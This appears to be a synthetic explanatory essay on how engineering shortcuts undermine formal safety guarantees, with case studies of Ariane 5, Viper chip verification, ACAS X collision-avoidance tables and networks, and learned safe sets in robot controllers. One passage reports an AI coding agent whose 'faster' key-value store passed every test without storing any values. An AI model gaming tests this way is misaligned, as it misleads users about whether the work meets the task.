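# How engineering shortcuts void the formal guarantees of safety mechanisms

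## What a formal guarantee promises and what a shortcut can do to it

A formal guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has this property". Engineers want such guarantees for flight controllers, encryption schemes and machine-learning systems because a proof covers every case its assumptions allow, not just the cases somebody tested. But a mechanism that follows the mathematics exactly is often too slow or too expensive to use. Engineers then take a shortcut, which is a change that makes the mechanism fast or cheap enough to use, and sometimes the shortcut changes something that an assumption describes. The program keeps running, and people go on trusting a proof that may no longer apply to it. One well-documented accident followed this pattern, although it involved no formal proof.

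### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby, and the software was nearly the same as on the older Ariane 4. Within a tenth of a second of each other, both units tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, but the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value that format can hold. Neither unit had code to handle the resulting error, so each shut down its processor, as its specification required. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles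 to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Engineers had deliberately left that conversion unprotected. The project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, and protecting every conversion would have taken processor time. The engineers reviewed the operations that could fail, found seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was "horizontal bias", which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Their reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, whose early trajectory keeps the value well below the limit, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

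This was an engineering argument, not a formal proof. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) describes a theoretical analysis that was right for Ariane 4 and classes the accident as an error of reuse. The board was more critical of the reasoning, finding that the designers had not fully understood what values the variable might take after lift-off. If so, the conclusion held for Ariane 4 although nobody had worked out exactly why, and later engineers had little to recheck.

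The board also found no reference in the source code to the justification. According to Jézéquel and Meyer, the requirement that the value fit into 16 bits did appear in a document, but in an obscure part of it. The partners had all agreed to the assumption, and the volume of paperwork unintentionally hid it from outside reviewers. The Inquiry Board recommended, among other things, that the project identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values that equipment supplies, and that it give those documents the same attention as the code.

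### The parts of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee has more structure than the Ariane argument had, and an early attempt to verify a computer chip illustrates its parts. A British defence laboratory designed the Viper microprocessor for safety-critical uses. From 1986 a group at Cambridge worked on proving it correct, and Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* describes what her proofs did and did not cover.

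The *property* is what somebody wants to be true. For Viper it was a specification of how each instruction should change the memory and the visible registers. The *proof model* is the mathematical description that the proof is about, as distinct from the system that runs. Cohn's most detailed one represented the chip as a set of blocks, such as an instruction decoder and an arithmetic unit, that pass information to each other at fixed clock cycles. The *assumptions* are conditions that the proof needs and does not itself establish: here, that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction, that its time-out counter does not start at the maximum, and that it is not already signalling an error. The *theorem* joins these together. Cohn proved that, if the assumptions hold, each instruction leaves the registers of the block model in a definite state. (She had not finished the further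 step of comparing those states with the specification.)

No theorem covers the remaining claim, the *correspondence* between the physical chip's behavior and the model's. Logic applies to descriptions, and neither a chip nor a designer's intention is a description, so for Cohn a hardware proof always relates one model to another. The designers had supplied the block model partly as a diagram, and when Cohn first translated it into logic, she swapped the names of two lines. Her inferences from the flawed version were valid and the results looked plausible, so she noticed the mistake only later, through an unsystematic inspection.

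Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the whole arrangement into one line. Let *m* be the model, *x* the data and other material that engineers used at design time, *w* the real system and *e* its environment, and let *u* stand for all four together. Then

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

where the symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, which mathematicians can prove about the model without ever seeing the machine. G is the operational guarantee, a claim about the real system that experience could show to be false. A is the set of assumptions that carries one over to the other, and in this formula it includes the correspondence. When an engineer changes the running system and leaves the model as it was, *w* changes and *m* does not. Ĝ stays proved. A may have become false, and then nobody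 has grounds for G.

A theorem remains true even when a system violates its assumptions. Suppose a manufacturer has proved that the inside of a refrigerator stays between 3 and 6 degrees as long as the machine has power and nothing inside it gives off heat. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagined a customer who puts a plugged-in toaster inside the refrigerator and complains about the temperature. The toaster violates the assumption that nothing inside gives off heat, so the theorem no longer implies anything about this refrigerator's temperature. It might get too warm, or it might stay at 5 degrees all day if the toaster is weak enough.

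Smith worried mainly about whether the model corresponded to the world. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith argued that a proof that the program met its specification would probably not have helped, since the designers' model did not include the moon. The record of civil aviation is consistent with this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the implementation against its safety requirements. Investigators have instead found faults in the requirements and in the underlying assumptions about hazards and the environment.

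Researchers who publish guarantees seem to state their assumptions about the model more readily than those about the world. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control, such as robots and aircraft). Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, even though a controller with wrong information about its surroundings can hardly keep a safety guarantee. Some of the modelling assumptions may include sensing conditions, so these figures probably overstate the neglect of sensing somewhat.

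### Four statuses

After a shortcut, a guarantee has one of four statuses.

| Status | What is left | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | A proof still covers the original claim | An engineer swaps in a faster 8-bit adder and checks its answer on all 65,536 pairs of inputs |
| Weakened | A proof covers a smaller claim | A controller had a safety proof for every starting state and now has one only for starts inside a stated region |
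| Unproved | No proof applies, and nobody knows of a failure | Advertisers called Viper's gate-level design proven, and nobody had formally proved it |
| Refuted | Somebody has shown a failure | The value that supposedly could not overflow does so on Ariane 5 |

The adder is an unusually easy case. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a problem so bounded that engineers can write down both what they want and every condition that matters. Even then, the check covers only the sums, and whether the faster adder overheats is a separate claim.

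Weakened guarantees are common and often legitimate. Li and colleagues found that many published safety and robustness results hold only from a declared set of starting states. The danger is that someone who later uses such a result will assume it holds from every starting state.

Promotional material for Viper's buyers stated that the chip's gate-level logic, the level closest to the circuit, "has been proven to conform" to the mathematical specification. Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level. One of the designers had checked the gates with a new simulation method, which is evidence but not a proof, and the chips may well have been fine. "Unproved" describes what people know about a system, so a new proof can restore the guarantee, and a single counterexample can change "unproved" to "refuted".

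Ariane 5 belongs in the last row only by analogy, because there was no proof to invalidate. It shows that a status applies to a claim about a particular system in a particular use, since the same routine was safe from this overflow on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

### Why tests miss the loss

A shortcut can void a formal guarantee without immediately changing the safety mechanism's output. Similarly, an unplugged refrigerator is no longer guaranteed to stay cold, but a thermometer inside it will still read 4 degrees for a good while.

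Most software tests supply an input and compare the output with the expected one. An engineer who takes a shortcut has normally made sure that the outputs still match on ordinary inputs, because otherwise colleagues would call it a bug. The formal proof also covered rare inputs, which tests cover least. Some properties can be lost without making any output incorrect. For example, an encryption program that reuses a random value it should have used only once will still decrypt every message.

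Krentsel and colleagues describe an extreme case, again without a formal proof. Someone asked an AI coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program kept a single seed number and regenerated them on demand. It passed because the tests compared outputs, and the regenerated values were correct. A machine-checked proof would not have helped, because nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its clients give it.

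Extensive testing on Ariane 5 missed the fault. The supplier subjected the inertial unit to harsher physical conditions than expected in flight, but nobody tested it on the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. The project had first planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it chose software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The models did not reproduce the unit's overflow. Smith had warned eleven years before the accident that a simulation tests a program against a model without showing whether the model fits the world.

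The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault. Testing can therefore reveal a lost guarantee if it checks the assumption behind the guarantee. Engineers could have checked on the ground whether horizontal bias would stay within 16 bits on Ariane 5's trajectory, but they first needed to know that the software depended on it.

### Speed, reuse and plain mistakes

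The people who left the conversion unprotected knew of the risk but did it for speed, and they could have recorded that reason next to the code. The Ariane 5 project inherited the unprotected conversion and the routine around it, which aligns the inertial platform before launch and does nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, letting the routine run for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode avoided a long realignment if the countdown was held late. Ariane 5 had no such need, but the project kept the feature for commonality, presumably, the board thought, because nobody wanted to change software that had worked.

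Someone who inherits a shortcut may not know about it. Jézéquel and Meyer would therefore write the limit into the code as a precondition, an explicit statement of what an input must satisfy, and they think this would probably have prevented the crash. They may be right, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so someone would still have had to find the trajectory values to compare with the precondition.

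A guarantee can also lapse without any change to the program. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program for graphics processors that runs correctly until a driver update cuts the memory available to it.

Cohn's swapped line names were a plain mistake rather than a shortcut. Nobody chose them and they saved no time, so there was no justification for a later reader to look up. Careful review may catch such an error. A record of assumptions helps with shortcuts, because somebody had a reason for taking them and the next engineer needs to know whether it still applies.

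For critical systems, that record belongs in the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it should also give the people who deploy the system the reasons for trusting it and the assumptions and limits of that trust.

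## Precomputed tables and the regions a proof covers

Some controllers rely on an optimisation problem to choose each action, but solving it takes far longer than the time they have to respond. Engineers therefore solve it in advance for a grid of possible situations and store the answers in a table. In operation, the controller looks up the stored points around its actual situation and interpolates between their values. This makes a proof harder because the stored answers come from a simplified model of the world and because nearly all real situations fall between the stored points. Researchers have studied both problems in detail on ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid each other.

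### How ACAS X chooses its advice

Large passenger aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Its designers wrote it as a large collection of if-then rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), changing any rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore began a complete redesign, ACAS X, whose advice comes from an optimisation. ACAS X is now an accepted international standard, but TCAS is still the mandatory system.

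*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how the version for airliners works. The designers started from a Markov decision process, a model that takes each state of an encounter and each possible piece of advice, or "advisory", and gives the probabilities of what happens next. They assigned a large negative value to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They also assigned a small negative value to issuing an advisory, because needless alerts distract pilots.

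Distances and speeds vary continuously, so the designers replaced them with a finite grid. The altitude difference between the aircraft, for example, has 45 possible values, which are 50 ft apart near zero and much further apart at the extremes. A method called dynamic programming then computes a score for every advisory in every grid state. In its standard form the calculation is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

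where *Q(s,a)* is the score of advisory *a* in state *s*, *R* is its immediate value, and *P* is the probability that state *s′* comes next. Each score depends on the scores of all the states that might follow, so a computer cannot work out one of them without working out a great many others. ACAS X has to update its advice about once a second, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The designers therefore ran the optimisation beforehand and stored the scores.

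In flight, the system estimates the state of the encounter from its sensors and finds the surrounding grid points. It averages their scores for each advisory, giving nearer points more weight, and picks the advisory with the highest average. It also computes some scores on board to adjust the choice for factors such as how close the ground is. The pilot then sees and hears an instruction such as "Do Not Climb", unless the best choice is "Clear of Conflict", which requires no action.

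This procedure does not prove that the advice is safe. The optimisation finds the best policy for the simplified model and the chosen values, and that policy may allow a small risk of collision to avoid many alerts. No system could prevent every collision, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close to avoid each other. Jeannin and colleagues therefore asked in which states a given advisory is provably safe, and how often the table gives a provably safe advisory.

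### Safe and safeable regions

The table defines more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many for Jeannin and colleagues to verify directly with the methods they had. Instead, they built a separate model of two aircraft in continuous motion for their proof. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight horizontally, that the other aircraft (the "intruder") keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot starts to comply with an advisory within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration.

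Take an advisory to climb, and suppose that the pilot reacts at once. Let *v* be the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder, *v*ₗₒ the higher speed that the advisory demands, and *a*ₗₒ the minimum acceleration. A pilot who does no more than the advisory requires will have climbed, after *t* seconds, by

$$h_n(t)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a_{lo}}{2}t^2+vt & \text{if } 0\le t<\dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a_{lo}}\\[2ex] v_{lo}t-\dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

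The first line is the curved part of the path, while the aircraft accelerates, and the second is the steady climb that follows. A pilot who climbs harder will be above this path. So if the intruder starts at horizontal distance *r* and relative height *h*, and the aircraft close at speed *r*ᵥ, the advisory is safe when, at every time *t*,

$$|r-r_v t|>500\text{ ft}\quad\text{or}\quad h-h_n(t)<-100\text{ ft}.$$

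The condition means that the intruder is always either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. The states that satisfy it form the advisory's *safe region*. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover that checks every step to prove that no near collision can occur in the model as long as every advisory satisfies its condition. They extended the result to pilots who react late.

The condition refers to every future moment, which makes it slow to check. They therefore derived a second version that needs only simple arithmetic on the current state, and proved the two equivalent. This shortcut preserves the guarantee, but the equivalence holds only under some basic assumptions, such as certain constants not being negative, and carrying the safety proof over to the fast version originally took more than 200 proof commands. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduced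 that to 16 with a method for moving a proof from one version of a system to another.

A safe advisory prevents a near collision even if the pilot follows it forever. ACAS X does not need every advisory to be safe in this sense, because it can issue a new one a second later, and it often begins with a mild instruction that it strengthens only if necessary. When Jeannin and colleagues tested the full system on states where the table's advice was not safe, a later advisory resolved many of the encounters. They therefore defined a weaker condition. An advisory is *safeable* if the pilot can follow it for a short time and still avoid a near collision by then switching to a suitable second advisory, which either strengthens or reverses the first. Outside the safeable region, once the pilot has followed the first advisory, there may be no second advisory that prevents a near collision.

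### How the table compared with the proof

The table holds scores for about 648 billion states, each a combination of distance, speed, direction and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues checked the top-scoring advisory in these states against the proved conditions, which took about eight days on a 480-core cluster. They called a state a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition but another available advisory passed it, and unresolvable if no advisory passed. They repeated the check for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, so the results below are given as ranges.

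| | Safe condition | Safeable condition |
|---|---|---|
| States checked | About 196 billion, all with "Clear of Conflict" as the previous advisory | About 648 billion |
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 31.6 to 898.7 million |
| Unresolvable states | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

By subtraction, the table's advice was safeable in about 98% of the stored states. That figure is high largely because, in most stored states, the two straight courses never bring the aircraft within 500 ft of each other horizontally, so any advisory would pass.

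The number of counterexamples is also not the number of dangerous states, because Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary. The safeable condition, for instance, treats the second advisory as fixed from the start, whereas ACAS X chooses it later, when it knows how the pilot has responded. The number of counterexamples can also fall because there are fewer states in which any advisory could still pass. Jeannin and colleagues gave this explanation for finding fewer safeable counterexamples with a moderate pilot delay than with none.

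Some counterexamples did expose bad advice. In one, the intruder was 4,000 ft away and 600 ft higher, and the aircraft were closing at 200 ft per second. The pilot's own aircraft was climbing and the intruder was descending, so they would have crossed altitudes well before they met. The table returned "Do Not Climb". A pilot who obeyed and received no further advice would have had a near collision about 20 seconds later. The ACAS X developers had independently found this behavior in simulations and were already correcting it. An earlier paper, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), traces a similar case largely to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began improving.

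A later advisory could not have rescued the pilot in one of the safeable counterexamples. Two aircraft were 1,500 ft apart and both descending, with the intruder 300 ft higher and descending faster. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent, although an instruction to climb would have worked. The pilot was already descending at 2,000 ft per minute, and the strongest descent the system could demand, 2,500 ft per minute, was not enough to get out of the way.

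All these results assume that the system knows the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, but the real system works with several weighted estimates of the state. The comparison also left out the scores that ACAS X computes on board. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later relaxed one of the other assumptions. They identified regions and proved that, within them, the pilot always has some way to avoid an intruder that turns or changes its vertical speed within set limits.

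### Between the stored points

A table can have good advice at every stored point and still produce bad advice between them. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 6 at one grid point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. A is best at the first point and B at the second. Halfway between them, the average scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the system picks C. A check of only the best advisory at each stored point would not cover C. The 2015 paper by Jeannin and colleagues shows the same effect in a two-dimensional cell of the grid.

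The proved regions do not depend on the grid, so anyone can test a single in-between state against them. It is harder to show that no unsafe advisory ranks highest anywhere in a cell. If one advisory ranks highest at all the corners, it ranks highest throughout the cell, but cells where different advisories rank highest at different corners need a closer analysis. Jeannin and colleagues outlined such an analysis in 2015. In the 2016 paper, they still left it as future work and called their comparison a thorough test of the table but not a verification.

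This matters even when an encounter begins exactly on a grid point with safeable advice, because the theorem requires later advisories to satisfy the condition too, and a second later the aircraft will almost certainly be between grid points. The safety of the system's advice is therefore unproved for most states that occur in flight. The developers could use the proved regions to constrain the advice directly. The 2015 paper suggests three ways to do this, including an in-flight check that replaces any advisory that fails it.

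### From a table to neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn left or right. The raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Christensen and colleagues, and the table for turns still exceeds 2 GB after heavy thinning. A current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of this table, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

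A network gives an answer for any input, so the system no longer has to interpolate. But it only approximates the table's scores, and a check of the table would not cover it. (Jeannin and colleagues had in any case checked a different table, the one for climbing and descending.)

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool that can prove statements about such networks. Each network has 300 internal nodes, and each node computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. If one knew which nodes output zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The tool starts with a trial solution in which some nodes may have the wrong output, and it corrects these nodes one at a time. It considers a node's two cases separately only when that node keeps needing correction. The user specifies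 a set of inputs and a forbidden output, and the tool either finds an input in the set that produces that output or proves that there is none (rounding errors aside).

Katz and colleagues tried to verify ten properties. For two of them, they proved on 42 networks that "Clear of Conflict" is never the answer in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Another property, about the score of "Clear of Conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, held for 41 networks, and the checks on four others timed out. Four more properties held on the single network for which they were stated, and the check of another timed out. The remaining two properties failed. One failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behavior acceptable. The other failure exposed an input where a network disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain that network.

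These proofs cover a network's answer at a single moment. They do not show that the networks match the table everywhere, or that an aircraft following their advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left the question of collisions to future work and suggested combining their tool with the safe regions. Research on single answers has continued. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses the 45 networks as a benchmark for bounding the probability that an answer violates a property.

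### Whole encounters

A proof that aircraft stay apart has to cover the closed loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and the network gives advice again. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop for the 45 networks under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, so they could run the network on every possible input instead of reasoning about its internal structure. Then they worked backwards from all possible near collisions to check whether any normal starting position led to one.

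The method found such paths within a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed them without the rounding, the aircraft also collided under the original networks. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's course, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. These networks therefore do not avoid collisions throughout their operating range. Compression may not have caused every failure. In another case a slow aircraft could not get out of the way after the intruder came within the system's range, and Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help.

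The safety proof covers a narrower range of speeds. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second, the version with rounding never allows a near collision. The original networks allowed one at 964 ft per second. Because the proof relies on the rounding, it does not extend to the original networks even at the higher speeds. An operator who wanted the guarantee would have to install the rounding too.

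Random testing would probably have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number earlier researchers had used to evaluate the networks. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

Christensen and colleagues also rely on a finite set of inputs, but they use it to guarantee that their system matches a table. Their "Safety Net" runs each trained network on every grid point and stores the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first. They built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X. The networks alone were right at 99.65% of grid points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. With the corrections, both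 systems match their tables at every grid point and take up about 5 MB and 223 MB, respectively.

Christensen and colleagues tested their system only at every grid point, although they write in one passage that it was tested on every possible scenario. The system moves each real state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate, so its advice between points can differ from theirs. Other researchers proved agreement over continuous regions for an earlier Safety Net, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft at the same altitude. Neither group proved that the table's advice is safe, and a Safety Net will exactly reproduce a stored advisory even if it leads towards a collision.

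## Approximate safe sets in controllers

ACAS X does most of its optimising before the flight, but many robots and vehicles solve a new optimisation problem every few milliseconds as they move. For one common design, a short proof shows that the controller can stay within its limits forever if every plan ends inside a particular set of states. Engineers can rarely compute that set exactly for a realistic machine, so they use an approximation, which the proof does not cover. Many safety proofs also assume that the controller reacts continuously, but a computer reacts only when its clock ticks.

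### Why a next plan always exists

In *model predictive control*, the controller measures the state of the system at every time step and computes a plan for the next *N* steps that keeps a cost function low and respects every limit. It carries out only the first action of each plan.

A plan can respect every limit for *N* steps and still end in a state from which no further plan can. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) simulates an object moving along a line. Its position and speed must not exceed 10, and it can speed up or slow down by at most 20 units per second squared. It starts at a position of about 7.3 with a speed of 10, and the controller plans five steps of 0.05 seconds ahead. The first five plans all respect the limits, but the fifth ends at the edge of the permitted region. At the next step, no plan can respect the limits, so the solver raises an error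 and the simulation stops.

A controller has *recursive feasibility* if a first solvable planning problem ensures that all the later ones are solvable too. The usual way to get it is to require that every plan end in a *control-invariant set*, a set of states from which some permitted action always keeps the system inside the set. The proof builds the next plan out of the old one. Suppose the current plan leads through the states

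$$x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N, \qquad x_N \text{ in the set.}$$

The controller applies the first action and, if the model is accurate, the system arrives at *x*₁. The rest of the old plan, from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, still respects every limit but is one step too short. Because *x*ₙ lies in the control-invariant set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. Adding that action to the end of the old plan gives a full-length plan that again ends in the set. This plan may not be the best one, but it shows that a feasible plan exists, and the same argument works at every later step.

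When Fink adds such a set to the simulation, the controller brakes as hard as it can from the start and the object stays within its limits. The starting point is on the edge of the region where this is possible, so a small disturbance could still leave the controller without a plan.

Fink's system is linear, which makes the set easy to compute. One starts with a single state where the system can rest, adds every permitted state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The final set has flat sides, and a short list of linear inequalities describes it exactly.

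### Substitutes for the exact set

A robot arm's equations are nonlinear, and its safe set has curved boundaries that no short list of linear inequalities can describe. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues, 2023) states that such sets cannot be computed exactly for nonlinear systems in general.

Engineers can avoid the problem by making every plan end at a standstill. The states in which a machine can rest form a control-invariant set, so the proof holds. But the machine must then be able to stop within *N* steps, which can drastically reduce the number of states from which the controller works. Engineers can also leave out the final set and plan further ahead. A long enough plan guarantees recursive feasibility, but engineers usually don't know how long that is, and the computation may take too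 much time.

Lunardi and colleagues used a learned set. Let *V* be the set of states from which the arm can come to rest without breaking a limit. *V* is control-invariant, since the arm can follow its path to rest and then stay there. A neural network estimates, for each state *x*, the highest overall joint speed at which the arm can still stop in time. A state belongs to the learned set V̂ if

$$\lVert \dot q \rVert \le (1-\alpha)\,\varphi(x),$$

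where the left side is the arm's joint speed, φ(*x*) is the network's estimate and α is a safety margin. A margin of 10% cuts the permitted speed by 10%.

The margin is meant to keep V̂ inside *V*, but a smaller set is not necessarily control-invariant. The arm may have to leave V̂ temporarily on its way to rest, even though it stays in *V* and is safe. The proof then fails because it needs the added last state to lie in V̂. Overestimating a speed is worse, because a plan may then end in a state from which the arm cannot stop in time.

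When the set is not control-invariant, the solver may find no plan, but the controller still has to act. A common remedy is a *soft constraint*, which allows the plan to end outside the set but adds a large penalty to the objective if it does. The controller can then always continue, and a later plan may end in the set again. However, the penalty guarantees neither safety nor recursive feasibility.

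### The simulated arm

Lunardi and colleagues compared five controllers on a simulated arm with three joints. Each had to move the first joint to a target just short of its limit, from the same 100 random starting positions. The controllers computed a plan of 35 steps every 5 milliseconds. Three of them could also abort the task. When one of these three ran out of acceptable plans, it followed its last good one while a second processor computed a path from there to a standstill.

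| Controller | Completed | Aborted safely (2% / 10% margin) | Failed (2% / 10% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final set | 69 | – | 31 / 31 |
| Soft constraint | 69 | – | 31 / 31 |
| Soft constraint, with abort | 70 | 11 / 22 | 19 / 8 |
| Hard constraint, with abort | 70 | 8 / 21 | 22 / 9 |
| Receding constraint, with abort | 77 | 18 / 20 | 5 / 3 |

The number of completed tasks was the same at both margins. A failure means that the arm broke a limit.

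The controller failed exactly as often with the soft constraint as with no constraint. In the completed runs, the penalty raised the average cost by only 0.005%, which suggests it hardly changed the arm's movements. Lunardi and colleagues show one run in which the plans stopped ending in V̂ after a few steps. The controller with only the penalty kept moving the arm towards the target and drove the joint into its limit after about 0.4 seconds, while the version that could abort brought the arm safely to rest.

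The result for the hard constraint is more surprising, because Lunardi and colleagues had proved that this controller never breaks a limit. Their proof assumes that V̂ lies inside *V*, that engineers know an upper bound on the number of steps the arm needs to stop, that a second processor is available, and that it finishes before the arm reaches the end of its last good plan. The computation had to finish within 0.17 seconds and took at most 0.10, yet the controller failed 22 times at the small margin and 9 times at the large one. The most likely explanation is that V̂ was not entirely inside *V*, which fits the drop in failures at the larger margin. The theorem is still true, but its guarantee does not hold for this arm with this learned set.

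### A weaker assumption

Lunardi and colleagues propose the receding constraint. If the current plan passes through V̂ at step *r*, the next plan can pass through it at step *r* − 1, because the arm can keep following the old plan. The controller therefore imposes this as a hard constraint, which moves one step closer to the present with each new plan. The controller also penalizes plans that end outside V̂. When a plan enters V̂ at a later step, the hard constraint moves to that step, then starts moving closer to the present again.

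This controller only needs a set to which the arm can always return within *N* steps, a property that Lunardi and colleagues call *N-step control invariance*. They proved that the controller then has recursive feasibility, as long as the penalty is large enough and the model is accurate. Every control-invariant set, meaning one the arm can always stay in, has this property, but so do many other sets, so a learned set is more likely to qualify. However, computing an N-step control-invariant set exactly is currently just as hard as computing a control-invariant one, and nobody had shown that V̂ qualified.

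If V̂ does not qualify, the countdown can reach zero before a new plan enters the set. The controller then has to abort, which works only if the arm can stop from its current state. Lunardi and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. The program also differed from the one in the theorem, because its "hard" constraint was a penalty weighted 100 times as heavily as the other penalty.

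Lunardi and colleagues also assumed in the simulation that the controller would finish computing its path to a standstill in time. It has a single step of 5 milliseconds to do so, but the slowest computation took 80 milliseconds. The 18 and 20 safe aborts therefore show what the controller could do with a much faster solver.

*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, describes a controller that solves up to 35 planning problems at once. Each problem requires the arm to be in V̂ at a different step, and the controller chooses the plan that is in V̂ latest. In 500 runs per margin, it failed 13.4% of the time at a margin of 2% and 1.8% at a margin of 15%, though the starting positions differed between margins. The receding constraint failed slightly less often at the small margin and slightly more often at the large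 one, but the new controller always completed more tasks.

Fontanari and colleagues' most direct evidence about the learned set is how often attempted aborts failed. With the new controller, 91% failed at the 2% margin and 37% at the 15% margin. An abort starts from a state that the network has labelled safe, so these figures suggest that the label was often wrong when an abort depended on it. The new controller tended to abort when the first joint was very close to its limit. Like the earlier tests, these assumed that the path to a standstill would be ready within 5 milliseconds, which Fontanari and colleagues call optimistic. They had not yet tried the method on a real robot.

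Fontanari and colleagues also describe a shortcut inside the solver, which saves time by running only one round of improvement on each plan before the arm has to move. The resulting plan may not obey the arm's equations of motion, so the arm can break a limit even when the predicted path respects all of them. They therefore simulated each plan's actions forward and checked the resulting path. This check takes little computation, but it covers only the steps in the plan.

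### A certified approximation

An approximate safe set can keep its proof if a computer can certify the property that the proof needs. *Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) describes the set's boundary with a polynomial and searches for one that makes the set control-invariant. This requires certain expressions never to be negative. If software can write an expression as a sum of squares, that condition holds in every state, not just in sampled ones.

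The certified set lies inside the largest possible safe set and may be much smaller, so the guarantee is weakened but not lost. The search for the polynomial also requires that polynomials describe the machine's motion and the cost function. In exchange, the controller only has to solve a small, well-behaved problem during operation. Olucak and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated spacecraft that had to turn without exposing its sensitive instruments. Their proof, however, assumes that the controller updates its action continuously.

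### Barrier functions and the clock

The spacecraft controller uses a *control barrier function*, a popular tool for keeping machines within limits. The function *h* gives every state a number, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller may only choose actions *u* for which

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. (This α has nothing to do with the safety margin above.) One can think of *h* as the remaining margin. It may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the inequality therefore never leaves it. For many machines the inequality is linear in *u*, so a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one that a driver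 or another program wanted.

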